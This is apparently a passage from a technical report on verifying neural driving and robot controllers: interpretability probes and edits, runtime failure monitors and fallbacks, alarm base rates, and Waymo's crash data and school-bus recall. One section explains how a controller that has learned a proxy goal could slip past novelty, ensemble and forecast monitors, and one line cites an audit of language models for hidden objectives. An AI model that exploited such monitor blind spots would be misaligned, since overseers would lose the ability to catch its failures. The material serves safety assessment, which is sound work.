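In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked directly for a goal in one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with cheese only in a small region at the top right. In about 5,000 new mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. They conclude that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the maze. A certificate that named a single goal would have been wrong for this agent.

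A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The researchers looked at these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze. The agent's preferred action at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, but apparently carry other information too.

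Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5 often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze, as if there were cheese there. To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct path to a target. This score averaged 0.647 over all targets in medium-sized mazes, and editing all 11 channels raised the average to 0.695. Because the score is a per-step average, a score of 0.647 for a target ten steps away gives the agent only about a 1% chance (0.647¹⁰) of walking straight there.

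Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other cheese detectors. The edits were also oddly one-sided. Subtracting cheese-related activity made the agent seek cheese less, but adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more. Adding corner-related activity drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. An assessor who had tried only subtracting the corner-related activity might have concluded that the corner didn't matter.

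### Plans inside a puzzle-solving agent

A controller may also represent what it is about to do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in planner, and they wanted to know whether it had learned to plan during training.

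The researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent would enter each square and, if so, from which direction it would next do so. They also trained probes to predict whether the agent would push a box off each square and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the raw description of the board that the agent receives as input. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could work out the answer itself. The predicted routes grew from boxes and targets at the same time, changed when they were blocked, and became more accurate when the agent had to wait before moving.

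Finally, they added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90–99% of cases for the agent's path and 56–81% for the path of a box. As a baseline, random directions of similar size worked in 28–34% and 4–32% of cases, respectively.

This three-step procedure is probably the best model for a certification test, because each step checks an assumption that the previous step left untested. But the puzzle was an 8 × 8 grid that the agent could see in full, and the researchers had guessed the right concepts in advance. Finding an agent's plan also doesn't necessarily reveal its goal. Probes might show that the crossing car plans to stop in 20 meters, which a runtime monitor could use, but the car would have the same plan whether it was stopping for the pedestrian or for the other car.

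### Steering robot arms

Vision-language-action models are much larger, and most of the recent work on them uses robot arms. Because these models start out as language models, researchers can sometimes label a neuron by the words it makes more likely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found neurons related to words such as "slow" and "up" and fixed their activations at chosen values.

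In simulation, "fast" neurons produced movements about 28% larger on average than "slow" neurons. With a real arm, increasing "low" gave the lowest paths and increasing "slow" gave the smallest movements, but increasing "high" or "fast" changed little. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited commands while the researchers recorded what the edited model would have commanded, so the speed result is a prediction about motion. Häon and colleagues also found that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks, so an assessor could not assume that a label found before retraining still applied afterwards.

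Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them at every step of another. Excluding near-ties, the simulated arm followed the first task's path in 99.6% of cases with one model, π0.5, but in only 52.1% and 57.0% with two others. A real arm running π0.5 followed the inserted task in all 26 runs one way and in 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. It never switched tasks without an insertion, and it switched once in 48 runs with random directions.

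The researchers then moved the object 10–15 cm. Without an insertion, the arm went to the moved object, but in all 50 runs with inserted activations, it went to the object's old position. They take this as evidence that the model had learned movements tied to fixed coordinates rather than a concept of the task. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from this test alone. They inserted the recorded activations near the end of the component that generates the movements, where activations may already be close to motor commands, and replaying old commands would send the arm to the old position.

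The probing results show that, as in the toy network, activations can contain information that the network does not use. Probes identified the type of instruction from the activations with over 99% accuracy. But when the instruction told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. The instruction had more effect when the scene did not make the task obvious.

Even a close reconstruction of a model's activations can omit information the model needs to perform its task. Grant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features. One version captured over 95% of the variation in π0.5's averaged activations, but the model's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when it ran on the reconstructed activations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies attribution and intervention to π0.5 and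 another robot model to study where such models process changes in their instructions. Its authors know of no earlier systematic study of this question.

### From text to motion

An auditor can ask a language model questions and compare its answers with its activations. This is not possible with a controller that only outputs steering angles, and unless the controller was built from a language model, its neurons have no associated words. The auditor therefore has to supply the concepts through labeled scenes, and cannot train a probe to detect stopped cars, for example, unless someone has labeled them.

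Edits are also harder to judge. A small change to a steering command alters what the camera records next, so the assessor has to run whole drives and separate the edit's direct effect from its later effects. If an edit makes the car stop, it might have changed the car's goal or damaged its ability to drive.

### Whether an approval authority could use this now

An authority would need to know how often an inspection misses a proxy and how often it reports one that isn't there. None of the studies described here measures either rate. Most of the researchers started with a known behavior or a list of likely concepts, whereas an authority would have to find an unknown proxy.

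A blind audit could measure both rates. One team trains networks with known goals, and auditors who haven't been told the goals try to identify them. Researchers have begun to work on this problem in language models. Häon and colleagues cite *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that interpretability can help diagnose problems in practice. Success with a language model would not establish the error rates for a driving network, for the reasons above.

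For the crossing, a laboratory could train some networks on avenues and others on streets where pedestrians and stopped cars appear independently. It would test the networks at empty crossings to confirm which had learned the proxy, then give them all to auditors in random order. If the auditors raised no false alarms on ten sound networks, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 sound networks with no false alarms, and a similar limit on missed proxies would take 59 networks with the proxy and no misses. The result would hold only for proxies and networks like those in the audit.

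Suppose an audit catches 90% of proxies, wrongly flags 10% of sound networks, and 1 submitted network in 20 has a dangerous proxy (these figures are invented). Out of 1,000 networks, it would flag 45 with a proxy and 95 without one, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be false. The false warnings are tolerable if a paired test can check each one with little effort. The five proxies it would miss are more worrying, especially if the authority accepts a clean audit as a reason to test less.

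For now, inspection is therefore more useful for suggesting tests than for replacing them. In the toy network, attribution gave the wrong order of importance, but it also credited nearly half of the braking to a stopped car. A careful driver might have good reason to respond to that car, so the number proves nothing by itself. Still, an engineer who had never thought of stopped cars would now have a reason to remove one from the scene and rerun the test.

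An outside assessor would need the network's weights, permission to edit them, a simulator that runs the edited network, and enough of the training data to label scenes. Hilton and colleagues published their weights, so Langosco and colleagues could check the coin agent. Even a carmaker may not have the weights if it buys its driving system from a supplier.

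## Detecting unfamiliar conditions while the controller runs

Tests, proofs and inspections before approval will miss some situations, so manufacturers can add a runtime monitor, a component that watches the controller in operation and can trigger a fallback. The monitor has to raise an alarm early enough before the controller fails for the fallback to work, and stay silent otherwise.

### What the detectors measure

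Many detectors measure how far the current input lies from the training data. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, built one for robot arms run by vision-language-action models. They take the activations x just before the network's last layer, calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ over the training data, and score each new input by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

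(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions in which the training data hardly vary.

Another approach measures disagreement within an ensemble. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several driving networks on resampled versions of the same recordings. Each network estimates how likely a human expert is to drive a proposed path, and the detector computes the variance of the logarithms of these estimates. The estimates tend to be similar in familiar scenes because the networks share training data, but they may differ widely in unfamiliar ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a variant that makes small changes to the weights of one trained model and compares the resulting actions.

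A detector can also use prediction error. The car predicts something it can check moments later, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, and growing errors suggest that conditions have changed. Seligmann and colleagues apply a related idea to the controller's plans. A robot arm typically plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep differing, the controller probably has no stable plan.

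A detector can also learn to predict task failure directly. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the controller's activations from successful and failed runs. On simulated tasks not used in training, the better version of this detector gave a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one 78% of the time, on average. The best distance measure reached 74% and Mahalanobis distance 67%, while guessing would give 50%. Training the detector requires collecting failures, which is expensive and can be dangerous, and those failures may not resemble the ones that occur in new conditions.

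### Novelty that matters to the task

A street of pink houses may be far from anything in the training data and still be easy to drive on. Seligmann and colleagues point out that a controller can also fail when nothing it sees looks obviously unusual.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, therefore count a shift only if it raises the controller's average cost, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly a run went. They train the controller with a PAC-Bayes method that gives an upper limit C̄ on its average cost under the training distribution. Suppose it then completes n runs in new conditions, with average cost C′. The detector reports a harmful shift if

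C′ − √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n)) > C̄.

The square-root term allows for sampling error in the n runs. If C̄ is wrong with probability at most δ, the chance of a false report is at most δ + δ′. A mirror-image test, with its own error limit, reports that conditions are no harder than in training. When neither test succeeds, the answer is "unknown".

In one simulated experiment, a drone faced a new arrangement of obstacles that was about as easy as those in its training. Two standard detectors based on the network's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets as unfamiliar, while Farid and colleagues' method flagged 0.1%. In ten flights with a real drone, their method also detected strong wind from a fan. The drone's depth images don't show wind, so a detector relying only on the network's outputs could not have detected it.

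This detector can report a shift only after the controller has failed. Suppose the limit for the crossing car on the avenues is C̄ = 1%, with δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04. If the car fails in 20% of encounters on the quiet streets, the formula requires 45 encounters, so the car would fail to yield to about nine pedestrians before the detector reported a shift. A statistical test designed for rare failures would need fewer encounters, but it would still depend on failures that had already happened. The car would also need a way to record each failure to yield. Farid and colleagues suggest that future detectors could use predicted costs instead.

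### Handing control to a fallback

The standard way to combine a monitor with a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller, here the neural network, operates the system most of the time, and a monitor can hand control to a simple controller that engineers can analyze fully. As with a safety filter, engineers then don't have to prove anything about the neural network.

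Engineers have to prove that there is a set of recoverable states from which the fallback can always bring the car to safety. They must also prove that the monitor switches to the fallback before the car leaves this set, whatever the complex controller commands.

If the fallback takes time to act, the monitor has to switch to it much earlier. In the earlier braking example, a car traveling at 10 meters per second toward a pedestrian needed 10 meters to stop. Suppose half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the braking, and the network accelerates the car at 2 meters per second squared during that time. The car covers 5.25 meters, reaches 11 meters per second and needs another 12.1 meters to stop. The monitor has to switch at least 17.35 meters from the pedestrian, about 1.7 seconds before the car would get there at its original speed. On the icy road from that example, the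 distance is 35.5 meters.

The fallback must work in the conditions that caused the alarm. If fog blocks the camera's view, a fallback that steers by the same camera won't help. Stopping isn't always safe either, for example in a fast lane or on a railway crossing. If the monitor returns control to the learned controller as soon as the alarm ends, the engineers have to show that repeated switching cannot take the car out of the recoverable set.

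Like the safety filters described earlier, a Simplex monitor can base its decision on physical quantities such as distance and speed. If engineers replace that rule with a novelty detector, they can no longer prove that the monitor will switch to the backup controller in time, because the detector's score may not cross its threshold before the car leaves the recoverable set.

### A switch that adapts to its errors

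In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) switch between a fast driving policy and a cautious one. The car forecasts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps ahead and maintains an error margin q. Once it can check a forecast, it updates the margin:

new q = q + η(e − α).

Here e is 1 if the forecast error exceeded q and 0 if it didn't, α is the target share of such misses, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1, the margin q grows by 0.9η after a miss and shrinks by 0.1η otherwise. The cautious policy takes over when the forecast danger plus q reaches a threshold.

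If no error can exceed B, the share of misses over any W steps is at most

α + (B + η) / (ηW).

This holds under any distribution shift, but only as an average over time. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and η = 0.1, the limit on the share of misses is 11.1% over 1,000 steps and 37.5% over 40 steps, so the margin may be wrong often just after conditions change. A miss also means a bad forecast rather than a crash. Huang and colleagues require the cautious policy to be "eventually safe", meaning that the share of misses falls below α once q has stayed high for long enough, but a pedestrian could be hit before then. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that adaptive conformal methods for control generally don't provide probabilistic guarantees of safety.

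The simple switch nevertheless worked well on a simulated highway. Huang and colleagues trained the policies at 20–30 meters per second and then allowed speeds of up to 50. The fast policy drove for an average of 13.3 seconds out of a possible 40 before it crashed, while the switching policy lasted 34.9 seconds. The switching policy drove more slowly, averaging 25.3 meters per second instead of 36.0. A policy trained to use q as an extra input lasted only 20.1 seconds. Some switching runs still ended in a collision. The cautious policy could not stop the car because the simulator's minimum speed was 20 meters per second.

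### Early warnings in experiments

CARNOVEL, a benchmark that Filos and colleagues introduced in 2020, tests simulated drivers on roundabouts, hills and unusual turns absent from their training town. A planner that chose paths acceptable to every network in an ensemble completed 42% of the roundabout drives, compared with 20% for a single network of the same type. On hills, the figures were 87.5% and 70%.

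Filos and colleagues tested the warnings on 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash, measuring the uncertainty four seconds before each crash. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning sign, but a single network's estimate of how likely its own plan was did not help. Four seconds would be enough warning in the braking example above. Because every scene ended in a crash, the test does not measure how often the same alarm would go off during an uneventful drive.

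Later work on robot arms measures both. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 2,180 simulated runs, of which 1,258 failed. An AI model labeled the moment each failure became apparent, and an alarm counted as early only if it came by then. The researchers trained their own detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed run before that moment, so that it would learn what precedes a failure instead of what a failure looks like.

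The table gives the early-detection rate in percent, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%. In each cell, the first number is for tasks the detector was trained on and the second is for new tasks.

| Detector | New tasks | Familiar parts in new combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.9 → 40.2 | 67.0 → 47.0 | 67.8 → 39.0 |
| SAFE (one of two versions) | 64.6 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 41.2 | 62.5 → 30.1 |
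| Mahalanobis distance | 69.6 → 30.6 | 64.4 → 22.3 | 71.2 → 15.9 |
| Consistency of successive plans | 21.0 → 28.0 | 25.6 → 28.7 | 24.6 → 21.5 |

Mahalanobis distance did as well as the learned detectors on familiar tasks, but on new combinations and new skills it did little better than random alarms, or did worse. Even the best detector lost much of its accuracy when the tasks changed. On a real arm, VLA-TuG's score fell from 47.6 to 25.8.

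These scores also overstate how early the detectors give warning, because an alarm at the moment of failure counts as early. Podolinsky and colleagues could pause their robot arm and correct its course, which is not possible with a moving car. In two examples with a real arm in *SAFE*, the alarm came only after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of its grip.

Podolinsky and colleagues then set alarm thresholds with a statistical test that limits both false alarms and missed early detections. Depending on the limits requested, the test could not certify any threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, which is useful because an engineer learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough. When it did certify one, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of certified experiments and the detection limit in 57–90%. A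 common conformal method met its false-alarm limit in at most 21%. The new method is clearly better, but the false-alarm limits were between 10% and 50%, which would be intolerable in a car.

A monitor's accuracy depends on the controller it monitors. On the same real-world task with cups, Seligmann and colleagues' combined detector had an average precision of 0.93 with one robot model and 0.63 with another. Some of the difference may come from how often each model failed, but a manufacturer that retrains its network should still test the monitor again.

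### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 situation in 10,000 is hazardous, and a monitor detects 95% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million situations, the monitor detects 95 of the 100 hazards and misses 5. It also raises 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 harmless situations, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are real.

In general, if π is the share of hazardous situations, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

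share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to guarantee that at least 58–71% of alarms are real, depending on the limits chosen. These percentages are high largely because about 58% of the runs in their data failed, so random alarms would also be right about 58% of the time. Even the 71% guarantee implies only that an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If only 1 run in 10,000 were hazardous, the same detection and false-alarm rates would guarantee only that roughly 1 alarm in 5,600 is real. The detector may do better than its guarantee.

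The false-alarm rate in the driving example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. Requiring two monitors to agree could achieve this if their errors were independent. A million situations would then produce about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, with 10 hazards missed. Two monitors that share a camera or training data will tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring them to agree would prevent fewer false alarms.

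How much false alarms matter depends on the response to them. If a car slows slightly in 1 harmless situation in 100, few passengers will mind, but braking hard each time may cause rear-end collisions.

The share of alarms that are real also changes with location. In 1,000 encounters on the quiet streets, where 200 are hazardous for the crossing car, the same monitor would raise 190 real alarms and 8 false ones. On the avenues, it would raise about 1 real alarm and 10 false ones. An engineer who tuned the monitor on the avenues might make it less sensitive to reduce false alarms, causing it to miss more hazards on the quiet streets, where nearly every alarm would be real.

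### How the crossing car could escape detection

These calculations assume that the monitor responds to most hazards. It may miss the crossing car's failures entirely, because the street, the pedestrian and the empty lane are each familiar and only their combination is rare.

In this small example, a distance measure works only if it accounts for the correlation between features. Let p and c again stand for a pedestrian and a stopped car, each 1 if present and 0 if not. Suppose 1 training scene in 1,000 has a pedestrian alone, and the rest are split equally between scenes with both and scenes with neither. A detector that measures the distance from the mean in standard deviations for p and c separately, then adds the squares, gives every scene a score of about 2, including the dangerous scene with a pedestrian alone. The full squared Mahalanobis distance accounts for the fact that p and c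 nearly always agree, so it gives the ordinary scenes a score of about 1 and the pedestrian alone a score of 999.

So a distance measure can in principle detect an unusual combination of familiar things. But a real network has thousands of activations, which may not represent stopped cars and pedestrians so neatly. Many harmless combinations, such as a pedestrian with an umbrella beside a yellow bus, are just as rare and would also get high scores. The robot-arm results for new combinations of familiar parts suggest that these problems are serious in practice.

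Ensembles have a different weakness because all their networks can learn the same proxy. If every network learned to stop only where other cars have stopped, they would all output "drive on" when no other car had stopped, even where stopping was required. If each of five networks independently has a 90% chance of learning this proxy, there is a 59% chance that all five learn it. They would then not disagree, so the ensemble would give no warning.

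Checking forecasts or plans would probably not catch the failure in time. The crossing car may predict the other vehicles correctly and follow a smooth, consistent plan as it drives past the pedestrian. Its forecast for the pedestrian might prove wrong when the person steps back, but by then the car has failed to yield. A learned failure predictor would need examples of this failure, and 10,000 avenue encounters contain only about ten. A monitor that detects when the car leaves its operational design domain would not raise an alarm, because the quiet streets lie inside that domain.

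An independent check that the car yields to pedestrians is much more likely to catch these failures. It could use its own pedestrian detector and a map of crossings, and trigger the brakes whenever a pedestrian has the right of way but the planned path doesn't include a stop. Like a safety filter, this check works whatever the controller's goal is, and it can catch failures in scenes that look ordinary. If it catches 95% of the failures in time, the failure rate on the quiet streets falls from 20% to 1%.

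The check must be independent of the driving network. If it takes its input from that network, it may miss the pedestrian whenever the network does. Even a separate detector could have learned to look for people next to stopped cars if it was trained only on avenue images, so the check needs different training data and preferably a different sensor. It must also distinguish people waiting to cross from people chatting on a street corner.

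Its interventions could also be used in Farid and colleagues' test, with each one counted as a cost. Most failures would then be counted without the car driving past anyone. On the quiet streets, the test would detect a harmful shift after about 50 encounters. Engineers could then run paired tests on those encounters to find out which cue the controller was following.

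## What deployed vehicles have shown

Some automated cars have passed their makers' checks and carry passengers with no one at the wheel. Most of the public evidence about them comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's documents describe separate functions inside its system, such as predicting what other road users will do, so its record is evidence about a complete automated driving system (ADS) rather than one learned controller.

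### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts and intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences, with the human benchmark treated as exact.

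| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes / expected human crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 / 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 / 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 / 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The differences are large even at the unfavorable end of each interval, but they vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. In front-to-rear crashes the reduction was only 48% (88 against 169), perhaps because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

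The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covers the first 7.14 million miles. The reported rates were 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate reflects only about three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 1.2. A later paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles. Nearly four-fifths of the current mileage is therefore outside the peer-reviewed results, although Waymo publishes the data outsiders need to repeat the calculation.

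### What the human benchmark includes

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and state estimates of the miles people drive, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways in the counties where it operates. Crash rates depend heavily on where a car drives. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Because a company could otherwise look safer just by driving on easier streets, Waymo weights the human rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there.

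Police never hear about many minor crashes, while Waymo must report even slight contact. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

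Other differences are harder to remove. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a fair measure of whether replacing today's driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but a weaker test of the UN requirement that an ADS be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Waymo has compared its system with a model of an attentive, sober driver, but no crash rate exists for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

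Outside assessments of Waymo's overall safety record are mostly favorable. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

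Several outcomes remain too rare to compare. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable result, and it has driven too little on freeways for a comparison there. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 1.9. But average human drivers would also have none over that distance about 15% of the time. Across all five cities, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

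### Passing stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while students were getting off. A local television station aired video of the incident.

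NHTSA learned of it from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, recorded in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency knew of only one incident but thought earlier ones likely, since Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign weren't visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

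Austin's school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software flags possible violations, and staff at the camera company review them. If the district's police agree that a violation occurred, they mail a citation to the vehicle's owner, an assistant police chief explained in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. By November 20, the district had used this footage to document 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since August, including one while a student was still in the road.

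Waymo's own monitoring had also detected the problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on December 10, Waymo reported that its staff flagged an event on September 22 in which a car slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. In October, engineers investigated an increase in such events and found a cause. Waymo installed a software fix between November 5 and November 17, before the formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

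Waymo said the cause was an unintended effect of a software release dated August 20, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Its cars have features meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

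This is a real example of the danger from updates described in the discussion of approval rules, since the feature that moved the car already existed and only the predictions had changed.

### After the fix

The Austin district told Waymo on November 20 that five violations had occurred since the company's November 5 assurance. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the new software, because the rollout wasn't finished until November 17. That can't explain the later violations, which the district recorded on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12.

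In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Waymo said it used the session to collect data on different light patterns. The district's transportation director said that two or three more violations followed the test. If the remaining failures depended on surrounding traffic, a parking lot might not have reproduced them.

The district also asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when students use the buses, and said Waymo refused. In a November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had suspended operations at those times, developed a fix or planned a recall.

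On January 23, 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, opened its own investigation. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo car passed a school bus on January 12. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

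Unlike in the failure Waymo described in its recall, the car stopped and requested remote help, which is a reasonable fallback when a system is uncertain, but the response was wrong. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate inquiry has since raised concerns about how much companies rely on remote workers. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another pass on March 25.

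On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but the query is not a finding that the fix failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026."

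### Counts without a denominator

Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it helped a great deal. The faulty release was in broad use for only about nine weeks before the rollout ended, and nearly a year passed between the end of the rollout and the query. Waymo's driving also increased, to more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026, according to the company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

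Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars met five times as many stopped buses after the fix as before it, and that the fix cut the chance of illegally passing each one by 70%. There would be 15 illegal passes after the fix for every 10 before it, so 60% of the total would come after the fix. NHTSA's statement and Waymo's claim of a major improvement would both be true, but the fix might still be inadequate, because the cars would still pass buses illegally at 30% of the original rate.

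An outsider needs to know how many times the cars met a stopped bus to tell how much the fix helped. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number, vehicle by vehicle, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo's public figure is much less precise. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer spoke of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country and said he was confident that the company's cars did better around buses than human drivers.

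The Austin citations can't confirm that claim. By mid-January, Waymo accounted for 24 of more than 7,000 violations, or about 0.3%. If its cars also made up 0.3% of the traffic that met stopped buses, they committed violations at about the same rate as other drivers. If their share was 0.1%, their rate was about three times as high as other drivers', and if it was 1%, about a third as high.

The assistant police chief made a different comparison, noting that about 98% of people cited did not receive a second citation that semester. This is a little unfair to Waymo, because a fleet meets many more buses than one person does and will collect repeat citations even at a low violation rate. But the cars also share their software, so a fault that one citation reveals may remain in all of them until somebody fixes it.

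Redaction makes the counts even harder to check. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the query document, reports that NHTSA marked both the total number of incidents and the number from the manufacturer as confidential. The document lists eight Austin citations, while press reports give 19 violations, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference.

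The public counts from the first months do not show that most incidents happened after the fix. Austin had documented 19 passes by November 20 and 24 by mid-January. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's count rose from six in early December to nine by late January. NHTSA must therefore have counted later incidents, or incidents known from other sources, that these figures leave out. Without the totals, outsiders cannot tell whether there were a few more incidents or hundreds.

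"No citations since March" is also limited evidence, because a citation requires a camera or a witness, a police decision and schools in session. Many districts may have no bus cameras, and a vehicle that illegally passed a stopped school bus there would probably leave no public record.

### How the failure coexisted with a good crash record

Crash statistics count harm, so they only partly measure how well a car drives. Waymo reported no collisions in the incidents covered by its recall, and the NTSB found none on January 12. Illegal passes without a collision don't affect any of the crash rates in Waymo's comparison. Those rates can also include crashes in which the car may have driven well. In Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour,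 and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If that is right, the car drove better than a careful person would have, but the event still counts as an injury crash.

Dangerous behavior can be too rare to affect crash comparisons. Suppose, pessimistically, that 1 illegal pass in 100 seriously injures a child. The 24 Austin passes would then add 0.24 expected serious crashes, while average human drivers would have had about 3.6 over Waymo's mileage in the city. A crash comparison could not detect an increase that small, although parents would rightly consider the behavior unacceptable.

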